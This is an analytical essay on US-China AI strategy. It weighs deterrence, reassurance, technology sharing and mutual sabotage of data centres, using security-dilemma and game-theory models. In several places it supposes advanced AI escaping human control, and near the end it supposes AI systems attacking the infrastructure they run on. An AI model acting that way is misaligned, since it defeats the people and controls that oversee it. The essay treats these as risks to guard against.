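# Trade-offs between deterrence, reassurance and technology sharing in AI strategy

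## The four approaches and what each one needs

Governments and researchers increasingly treat advanced AI as a source of national power that could change the military balance between the United States and China. A state that fears a rival's progress has four broad ways to make itself safer. It can protect itself against attack, leave itself open to attack so that the rival has less to fear, share technology with the rival, or build the means to attack. There is a sensible case for each, but they are hard to combine because a step that makes one state safer can frighten its rival, and reassuring the rival can leave the state more exposed to attack.

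Protecting a data centre can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Developers train the most capable AI systems in a few enormous data centres, and a state may well want to fortify the largest of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to build underground. The paper estimates that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and pushes the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival that sees the digging in satellite images can interpret it as a precaution, since anyone would guard an asset worth that much. It can also interpret the digging as preparation for dominance, believing that the builder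 intends to develop AI that other states would want to stop and is first taking away their ability to stop it. The tunnels would look the same in both cases. A rival that fears dominance also has reason to act quickly, because the site is easiest to wreck during construction. The paper warns that even rumours of such a project could set off this fear.

### What each approach asks of the rival

Protection against attack includes anything that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging if it does, such as bunkers, missile defences, better-secured networks and spare equipment. At first it requires almost nothing from the rival, since a bunker works whether or not the rival approves of it. But a state that is safe from retaliation can attack freely, so the rival later has to believe that the state will not use its new safety to do so.

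Accepted vulnerability means deliberately leaving something valuable within a rival's reach. Its purpose is reassurance, which means convincing the rival that one will not attack or dominate it if it holds back. The best-known precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences, because good enough defences on either side could have removed the fear of retaliation that restrained both. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that at several points in the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some capacity to win a nuclear war. For this approach to work, the rival must be able to see that the exposure is real, believe that it will last, and decline to exploit it. When both sides accept vulnerability, they are in mutual vulnerability, meaning that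 each can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it.

Technology sharing means giving another state AI models, chips, research results or the benefits they produce. It can narrow the technological gap that frightens a rival, or give the rival a stake in keeping the peace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, discusses two relevant proposals. "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits broadly, and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account that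 Hatz reports, because Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Sharing therefore requires the recipient to trust that the offer won't lock it into second place, and the giver to trust that the recipient won't use the technology as a weapon. Sharing safety technology also requires trust. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz describes, the more complex technologies called for close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

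Offensive capability is the means to attack a rival's territory, forces, networks or AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to expand their options for cyberattacks against AI projects, partly so that a government alarmed by a rival's progress does not have to resort to missiles. A state may want such tools to use them, but more often it wants the rival to know about them and be deterred. Deterrence requires the rival to believe that it will be attacked if it crosses a certain line, and that it won't be if it stays behind it. A growing arsenal makes the second belief harder to hold.

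### Threats and the promises inside them

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect punishment or failure. In deterrence by punishment, the attacker may get what it wants but would suffer more afterwards than the prize was worth. Nuclear retaliation is the standard case. In deterrence by denial, the attacker expects not to get the prize at all, because the target is too well guarded or too easy to replace. Punishment requires offensive capability, including weapons that survive the initial attack. It also requires will, since retaliation does not undo the damage and the victim might decide against it. Denial depends mostly on protection, and the attacker only has to judge its own chances of success, not the defender's resolve.

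Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial are easy to confuse in debates about AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, is named after nuclear mutual assured destruction, which relies on punishment. But most of what they describe is denial carried out with offensive tools, because a state has no reason to start a project that sabotage will make fail.

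Deterrence needs an assurance as well as a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling observed that the warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes he will be safe if he stops. Someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. The book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, makes the more general point that the victim must see the pain as depending on his own behaviour. Schelling warned that an enemy who expects an attack regardless has a stronger incentive to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. A state that adds to its arsenal but neglects its assurances may therefore end up less safe.

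Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, a threat intended to make someone act. A deterrent threat comes with an assurance that the rival will be left alone if it stays back, and each day that passes this way without shooting is evidence that the assurance holds. A compellent threat has to assure the rival that retreating a mile won't bring a demand for a second, and perhaps only a long record of kept promises can demonstrate that in advance. In AI, a threat meant to keep a rival from starting a project is deterrent, while a demand that it shut down a project already under way is compellent and raises Schelling's awkward questions about when the rival must act, how far it must pull back and what comes next. Schelling could point to the garrison in West Berlin as a force whose purpose nobody could mistake. AI development has no such border, so a government told to "stop" might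 reasonably ask whether it should halt one training run, cap the size of all of them, or delete a finished model.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the fear of it

The fear behind these threats is that one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. People who take this possibility seriously are usually thinking of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might speed up every kind of military research at once. Hendrycks and colleagues list as possible results a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

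It is doubtful that anyone could reach this position. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would need more than ordinary military superiority. It would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, note that this would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once, and they call the necessary capabilities speculative. The researcher whose definition they borrow considers such an advantage unlikely even if only one country had powerful AI.

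The doubt calms matters only partly, because governments act on their estimates of the future, and even a modest probability is enough to drive policy. A government that worries needlessly wastes money and goodwill, while one that relaxes wrongly could lose its independence for good. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the leading state uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They argue that a rival convinced of this might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The fear doesn't depend on Washington actually running the AI projects. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. But a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible,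 or whether the United States would get there and abuse it, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of all three.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

The two governments might still be in danger of war even if each knew what the other was thinking. James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to misrepresent it. They may also fail because of a commitment problem: even if both sides know everything relevant, they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal, because no authority above them can enforce it.

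A preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, arises from the second cause. Suppose state A is rising and state B is still strong. A would gladly promise to treat B generously in future to avert an attack today. But B can see that once A is stronger, A will be able to demand more and will have every reason to do so. On Fearon's account, B may attack even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack it, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. A's promise fails even if A is no greedier than any other state.

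Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change has to be. Let p be A's present chance of winning a war, Δ the amount by which that chance is about to rise, and d the fraction of everything at stake that a war would destroy. The winner takes what is left. If B fights now, it can expect a share of (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, A will be able to insist on (p + Δ)(1 − d), which is what A could then expect from fighting, and B keeps the remainder. For states patient enough that one period of concessions hardly counts, B does better by attacking whenever

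Δ(1 − d) > d.

If A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, fighting now is worth 40 per cent of the total to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 70 per cent, waiting is worth 44 per cent to B, so B keeps the peace. If it is about to rise to 80 per cent, waiting is worth only 36 per cent, so B attacks. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the value the two sides save by not fighting.

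The first implication for AI depends on how much an attack would destroy. If war would destroy half of what is at stake or more, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition, which fits the ordinary intuition about nuclear war. If an attack would destroy only 2 per cent, an expected shift of little more than two percentage points is enough. Quiet sabotage of a data centre, which would destroy little, seems much closer to the second case. The comparison is loose, since war settles the matter for good in Powell's model, while sabotage may gain no more than a year or two. Still, it suggests that governments could find preventive sabotage tempting long before they would consider preventive war.

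The second is speed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider two nations, one permanently behind the other in AI. If capabilities improve gradually as a country spends more on them, the weaker nation has little motive to attack, because it would lose and could live with the result of waiting. If capabilities jump, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, the weaker nation has more incentive to disable the other's AI. This is a form of Powell's large and rapid shift. Pruet and colleagues treat as unresolved which picture is right, though the risk of attack depends heavily on the answer.

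History partly supports this argument. German leaders ran grave risks in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon notes that nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. He thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself. Analysts disagree about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. At one extreme, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals will almost certainly act against a bid for dominance, while Patell and Guest cite other analysts who consider preventive conflict improbable.

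In Fearon's model, a rising state can hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength, and it may gain by doing so if that spares it an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that won territory let the others take compensating gains. This is probably the best theoretical argument for sharing technology with a rival. But handing over a source of power can create a new commitment problem while solving the old one. Fearon illustrates this with Finland in 1939, which refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use the improved position to press for more. Sharing AI chips and models raises the same problem, because they are also sources of power.

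### Where the United States and China stand

Both governments currently combine competition with a limited form of reassurance. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that they agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to China's account, Xi told President Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which must stay under human control (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, before a further summit in Shenzhen,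 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences and would keep competing, but that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be a very cautious form of technology sharing, and the terms announced in September don't limit what either country may build.

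### Six pairs, six conflicts

A state that pursues any two of the four approaches at once meets a conflict particular to that pair.

| Pair of approaches | Where they conflict |
|---|---|
| Protection and accepted vulnerability | Fortifying a site removes the exposure that reassured the rival |
| Protection and technology sharing | Openness with a partner reveals what secrecy was guarding |
| Protection and offensive capability | A shield makes its owner's own attack look safer to launch |
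| Accepted vulnerability and technology sharing | Shared technology can help the rival hit what was left exposed |
| Accepted vulnerability and offensive capability | Exposed weapons are most useful for striking first |
| Technology sharing and offensive capability | Shared tools can arm the rival, or repair the flaws one planned to exploit |

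## How precautions turn into a race

Two states that want only safety can still end up in a race. John Herz explained how in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the article that named the security dilemma. No state ever feels entirely secure, so each side's precautions prompt the other to take more, and both keep gathering power.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) tries to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. If it were always severe, states would hardly ever cooperate, and the political scientist Robert Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" He starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the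 rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, the others have more reason to doubt him.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows a government reasoning this way. Britain and Russia were both considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author noted that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. But if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

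### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that two things largely determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, which favours offence when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance depends partly on cost, which matters most for arms races. If less than a dollar of defence can offset a dollar spent on attacking forces, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the competition dies down. The balance also depends on timing, which matters most in a crisis. If striking first brings a large advantage, a frightened state has reason not to wait.

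Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can do as much damage as the balance itself. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a quick war that would favour the attacker, so they felt pressure to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

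The other variable is distinguishability, or whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Where it can, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and others can infer something about its intentions from the weapons it chooses. Fortifications are the classic defensive case because they cannot move into enemy territory, while weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive. But even fortifications can serve an aggressor. Jervis cites Churchill's account of the German foreign minister remarking in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid by invading Germany, and would change their policies accordingly. A rival might fear an underground data centre for the same reason.

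The security dilemma is worst when offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state then needs the weapons its rival fears even to defend itself, and the rival cannot know whether they are meant for defence or attack.

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the kind of conflict. Attackers seem to have the advantage against AI projects themselves, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that large data centres are hard to protect. The nuclear balance seems to favour defenders. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by experts who disagree with one another, James Fearon argues that even AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power.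 The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, where the advantage may lie with the attacker.

Even if Fearon is right, fear of a disarming attack could start a war. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a government might repeat the mistake of 1914 by attacking because it believes a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that belief is a technical fantasy.

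Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that the two uses are intertwined and often functionally identical. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres and would not be part of the ordinary economy until it succeeded. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

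Their exception faces a further difficulty. Commercial companies now lead much of the most advanced AI development, so even the biggest training runs are often civilian. A government could also recognise a superintelligence project without knowing what its owner wants it for. Spotting such projects would help two governments enforce a ban on them. Without a ban, a worried rival would only learn that the project it fears is under way.

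### A race in numbers

A simple game shows how much two states must trust each other to hold back. Each chooses between holding back and racing for advanced AI, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same values. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
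| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both is mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if

4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

A state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back should therefore race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint only 2.4. This is so even though the state would prefer that both held back, and the rival may prefer this too. The rival makes the same calculation, so if it suspects that the state's confidence has fallen below two thirds, it will expect the state to race and will race as well.

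If the value of racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from restraint at every level of trust. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Because racing is the better choice even with complete trust, reassurance alone cannot solve the dilemma, and the value of the outcomes has to change.

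If the value of restraint against a racer in the original table rises from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 1 + 3q and the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. Measures that help a society withstand attacks might have this effect, since a state that can survive a rival's cheating can take more risks on the rival's good faith. Jervis makes the point with a starving hunter, who will take the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions, whereas a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do.

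Protection does not always help in this way. If the same measures also make an all-out race more bearable, raising the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 3, the threshold returns to two thirds and the benefit disappears. Jervis saw a version of this problem in states that become safe by becoming much stronger than their neighbours. Such a state has less to lose if cooperation fails, and its neighbours have less reason to trust it. He thought a state was in the best position when it would suffer little from being cheated but a great deal from a lasting breakdown of cooperation.

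### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People disagree about whether AI development looks more like the original table or the version with a 5 in it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives a condition for telling the two apart.

In the model, two countries simultaneously make a single choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The countries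 have the same payoffs and information, and they agree on the size of the benefits and risks.

Accelerating while the rival does not raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the loss is larger than the gain, the two countries are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

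Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 60, and a country that holds back against a racer has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 40, or 8. If the shared cost is 6, both countries race. If it is 12, they may both hold back, but only with enough trust. Abraham and colleagues do not work out how much trust is enough, but their payoffs imply that the probability of the rival holding back must exceed the gain divided by the cost. Here that is 8/12, or two thirds, as in the table. At a cost of 40, it would be one fifth.

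The countries' incentive to race comes from the gap between first and second place, not from the value of AGI as such. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise the value of second place from 60 to 80, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 4. This is less than the cost of 6, so the prisoner's dilemma would end, provided the loser could rely on the winner to share.

The model assumes that racing does the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do, and that both countries suffer it even if the cautious one comes first. A country that expects its rival to race therefore cannot reduce the danger by holding back. This assumption may make racing look better than it is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk. If a second racer added more than 8 to the harm in the example above, holding back would be sensible even against a rival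 that was certain to race.

They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both keep to the baseline pace, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

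((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With a gain of 8 and a cost of 6, the bracket equals 2. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this round, the steady pace has to be worth only about 0.2 more than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to be worth 2 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is close. It may also be hard to sustain earlier, because companies that release better models sooner often earn more, and when they do, C is smaller than F.

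Threats can make up for some of this. If both countries would respond to any breach by racing permanently, and AGI is still far enough away, they can sustain steady development as long as it leaves both better off than an all-out race would. But the threat works only if each country can detect a breach.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. They start from the assumptions of those who advocate an American race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A technology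 able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could escape democratic checks at home. They conclude that these risks make winning the race worth much less than it appears.

In their numerical example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. On those figures, a state should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This fits their conclusion that governments could cooperate even with far from perfect ways of checking on each other.

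The example understates how much trust restraint requires. It makes falling behind only one point worse than a mutual race, yet Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state at a rival's mercy has suffered the worst possible outcome. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, a state must be 86 per cent confident that its rival will also hold back, up from 11 per cent. They describe a similar problem in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence will escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, with equally bad results. A government concerned only with its survival would build. High stakes make mutual restraint more valuable, but they also increase the trust it requires.

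Whether a government faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on whether it expects to control the AI it builds. A government that is confident of control may well prefer winning to mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that has doubts is more likely to be in a trust dilemma. Washington and Beijing may not have the same expectations. If one values a lone victory at 5 and the other at 3, the government with the lower value has to assume that its rival will race, even if it sincerely wants to hold back itself.

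### Are the two countries racing?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the competition might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI. Older arms races also carried the first two risks, but the third is new. Racing makes loss of control more likely because developers can build AGI faster if they neglect safety. It also leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the rivals to collaborate on it.

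These are reasons to think the cost c in RAND's model is large, but governments respond to the cost they perceive. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely but also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing at all. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. American policy is mixed. A congressional commission recommended a programme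 modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, but the government has since loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

This evidence should make an American official think China is more likely to hold back, though it is hard to say by how much. The evidence rests mostly on other analysts' readings of public behaviour, and a government that had decided to race would have good reason to hide it. The argument that American alarm could provoke a race is stronger, because it does not depend on knowing China's present plans. If Beijing concludes that Washington is racing, its best choice may change, just as the British memorandum recommended a railway because Russia might build one.

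There are some signs of how American programmes look from China. The reaction to AlphaGo showed that Chinese military researchers may treat a private company's achievement as part of American state power. Katzke and Futerman add that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on mutual vulnerability. An American project that promised to overcome nuclear retaliation would threaten that mutual vulnerability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman infer that such language would alarm Beijing and Moscow. Their inference is plausible, but it is not testimony from Chinese officials, and none of this evidence shows how likely Chinese officials think it is that the United States would hold back if China did.

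Some Americans see the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, while one in a close contest could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that the leading country would have to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

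The political scientist Sarah Kreps made a different case for speed in 2025. She argued that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period, and AGI might then help governments simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret each move. Kreps assumes that rivals can track one another's progress through signs such as published test results and how much computing power they use.

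The early Cold War is an awkward example for her argument, since the superpowers were developing weapons quickly and the uncertainty persisted. Miles Brundage, who argues the opposite side in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because competition encourages developers to cut corners. He observed in 2025 that outside testers usually had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

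Kreps's proposal needs development to be both fast and visible, which is unlikely in a race. She acknowledges that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so faster development would shorten a long period of uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. The nearer AGI is, the less uncertainty hurrying can avoid, and each year saved also leaves one year less for safety research.

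## Guarding AI data centres or leaving them exposed

A government that doesn't trust its rivals enough to limit its AI development might still limit it if it expects a rival to wreck whatever it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this expectation. Its oddest requirement is that states would have to leave AI data centres, the industry's most valuable buildings, open to attack.

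### How mutual sabotage would work

A state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project early whether it expects the rival to control the superintelligence or lose control of it, so it doesn't need to predict which will happen.

The trigger for sabotage is a "destabilising" project, one that could upset the balance of power. The original paper does not define this precisely, but in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A country only a few months ahead could come out of a recursion with an overwhelming lead. The size of the lead matters more than how capable any one country's AI is. If two rivals were sure to stay close throughout, neither would have much reason to attack.

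States would respond in escalating steps, starting with espionage and moving through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis criticises the scheme in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay written in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he sees two advantages in going step by step. The rival gets several chances to back down, and the attacker, who cannot be sure what will work, finds out whether mild measures are enough.

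To maintain the arrangement, governments would also need to tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and how far they would go to stop them. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allow enough outside scrutiny that nobody attacks a harmless site by mistake. They would also avoid fortifying their projects. If developers learned to train advanced AI on computers spread across many sites, states that valued the arrangement might have to agree to keep training in a few large data centres.

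Nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the upfront cost of the attempt. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 102. At a 10 per cent chance, the prize must be worth 910, and at 1 per cent it must be worth 10,000. Weapons that survive a first strike keep π, the chance of success, close to zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify a strike. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this safeguard because the follower can no longer retaliate once the leader has AGI that does what the leader wants. If the leader loses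 control of the AGI, the follower is ruined too.

MAIM is meant to fill this gap by having the rival strike before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that a saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who is responsible. They see MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can check on one another more reliably.

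Relying on preventive sabotage answers critics who fault MAIM for lacking a nuclear-style second strike. But it requires governments to judge what a rival is going to have, which they can get wrong, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an event that everyone can recognise. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because a state has to attack a programme only when threats have failed to stop it.

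### Why the buildings have to stay exposed

Under MAIM, each government restrains itself because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. If the United States moved its best data centres underground or made their networks impenetrable, China could no longer credibly threaten to sabotage them, while the United States could still threaten Chinese projects. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 to avoid the same problem.

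Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that if a rival fortifies its project while refusing to negotiate or open it to scrutiny, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and may consider "sober next steps". They don't specify these steps, but if the rival is already protected from milder kinds of sabotage, the remaining options are among the most escalatory.

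How much a state reveals about its intentions by hardening its data centres depends on how often peaceful states do the same. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is preparing a bid for dominance. If nine in ten aggressive states would harden their data centres, and six in ten peaceful states would too because they fear theft, news that the rival is hardening raises that estimate only to 27 per cent. If peaceful states had a firm custom of not hardening, and only one in ten broke it, the same news would raise the estimate to 69 per cent.

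A norm against hardening data centres would make violations more informative, but it would also make false rumours more dangerous. A company that dug a large basement for its cooling equipment might cause little alarm today and a great deal under MAIM. It could disprove a rumour that it was hardening the site only by letting outsiders inspect it, and a worried rival might not want to wait until the site was finished. This is an example of Powell's commitment problem, since nobody could enforce the owner's promise to house nothing threatening there.

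### The reasons to harden anyway

Owners of advanced AI have good reasons to guard it that are unrelated to dominance. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew up *AI Security Priorities* with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The agenda describes model weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and a target for foreign intelligence services. A thief who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the research. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

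Terrorists are a separate worry because threats do little to restrain them. A state that steals a model may use it cautiously for fear of retaliation, but a small group with no territory to lose might use it to design a biological weapon. Sabotage by a state can also cause widespread disruption, since many organisations may depend on one model. A rival might tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving its owner unsure whether to trust it with military work. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it. The state would then overestimate its own strength, which can lead to war.

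Hendrycks proposes security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. Security researchers grade the protection of AI on a scale whose top level, SL5, is supposed to withstand hostile states. Hendrycks considers SL5 remarkably hard to reach and much less important than SL3 or SL4, which he thinks are enough to stop insiders and non-state groups. Because states can deter one another, they could leave their projects open to sabotage by other states while keeping out people who can't be deterred.

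Physical defences against intruders are fairly easy to distinguish from defences against states. Guards, cameras and careful records of where the chips are can stop a gang of intruders but not a missile. Software is harder, because a repair that shuts out a criminal group may also shut out an intelligence agency using the same flaw. The skills of the two kinds of attacker may also converge. Gekker and colleagues note that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. If small groups gain abilities that only states used to have, a company will have to keep strengthening its defences just to keep stopping terrorists, and to other countries this will look like an attempt to keep out states.

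Letting a rival state copy a model also gives terrorists a second place to steal it from. If China copied an American model, the model's security would also depend on the Chinese agency that held the copy. Developers also have to guard against the AI itself. Gekker and colleagues want them to prepare for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this than any foreign intelligence service, so a developer who took loss of control seriously would want the defences that Hendrycks advises against.

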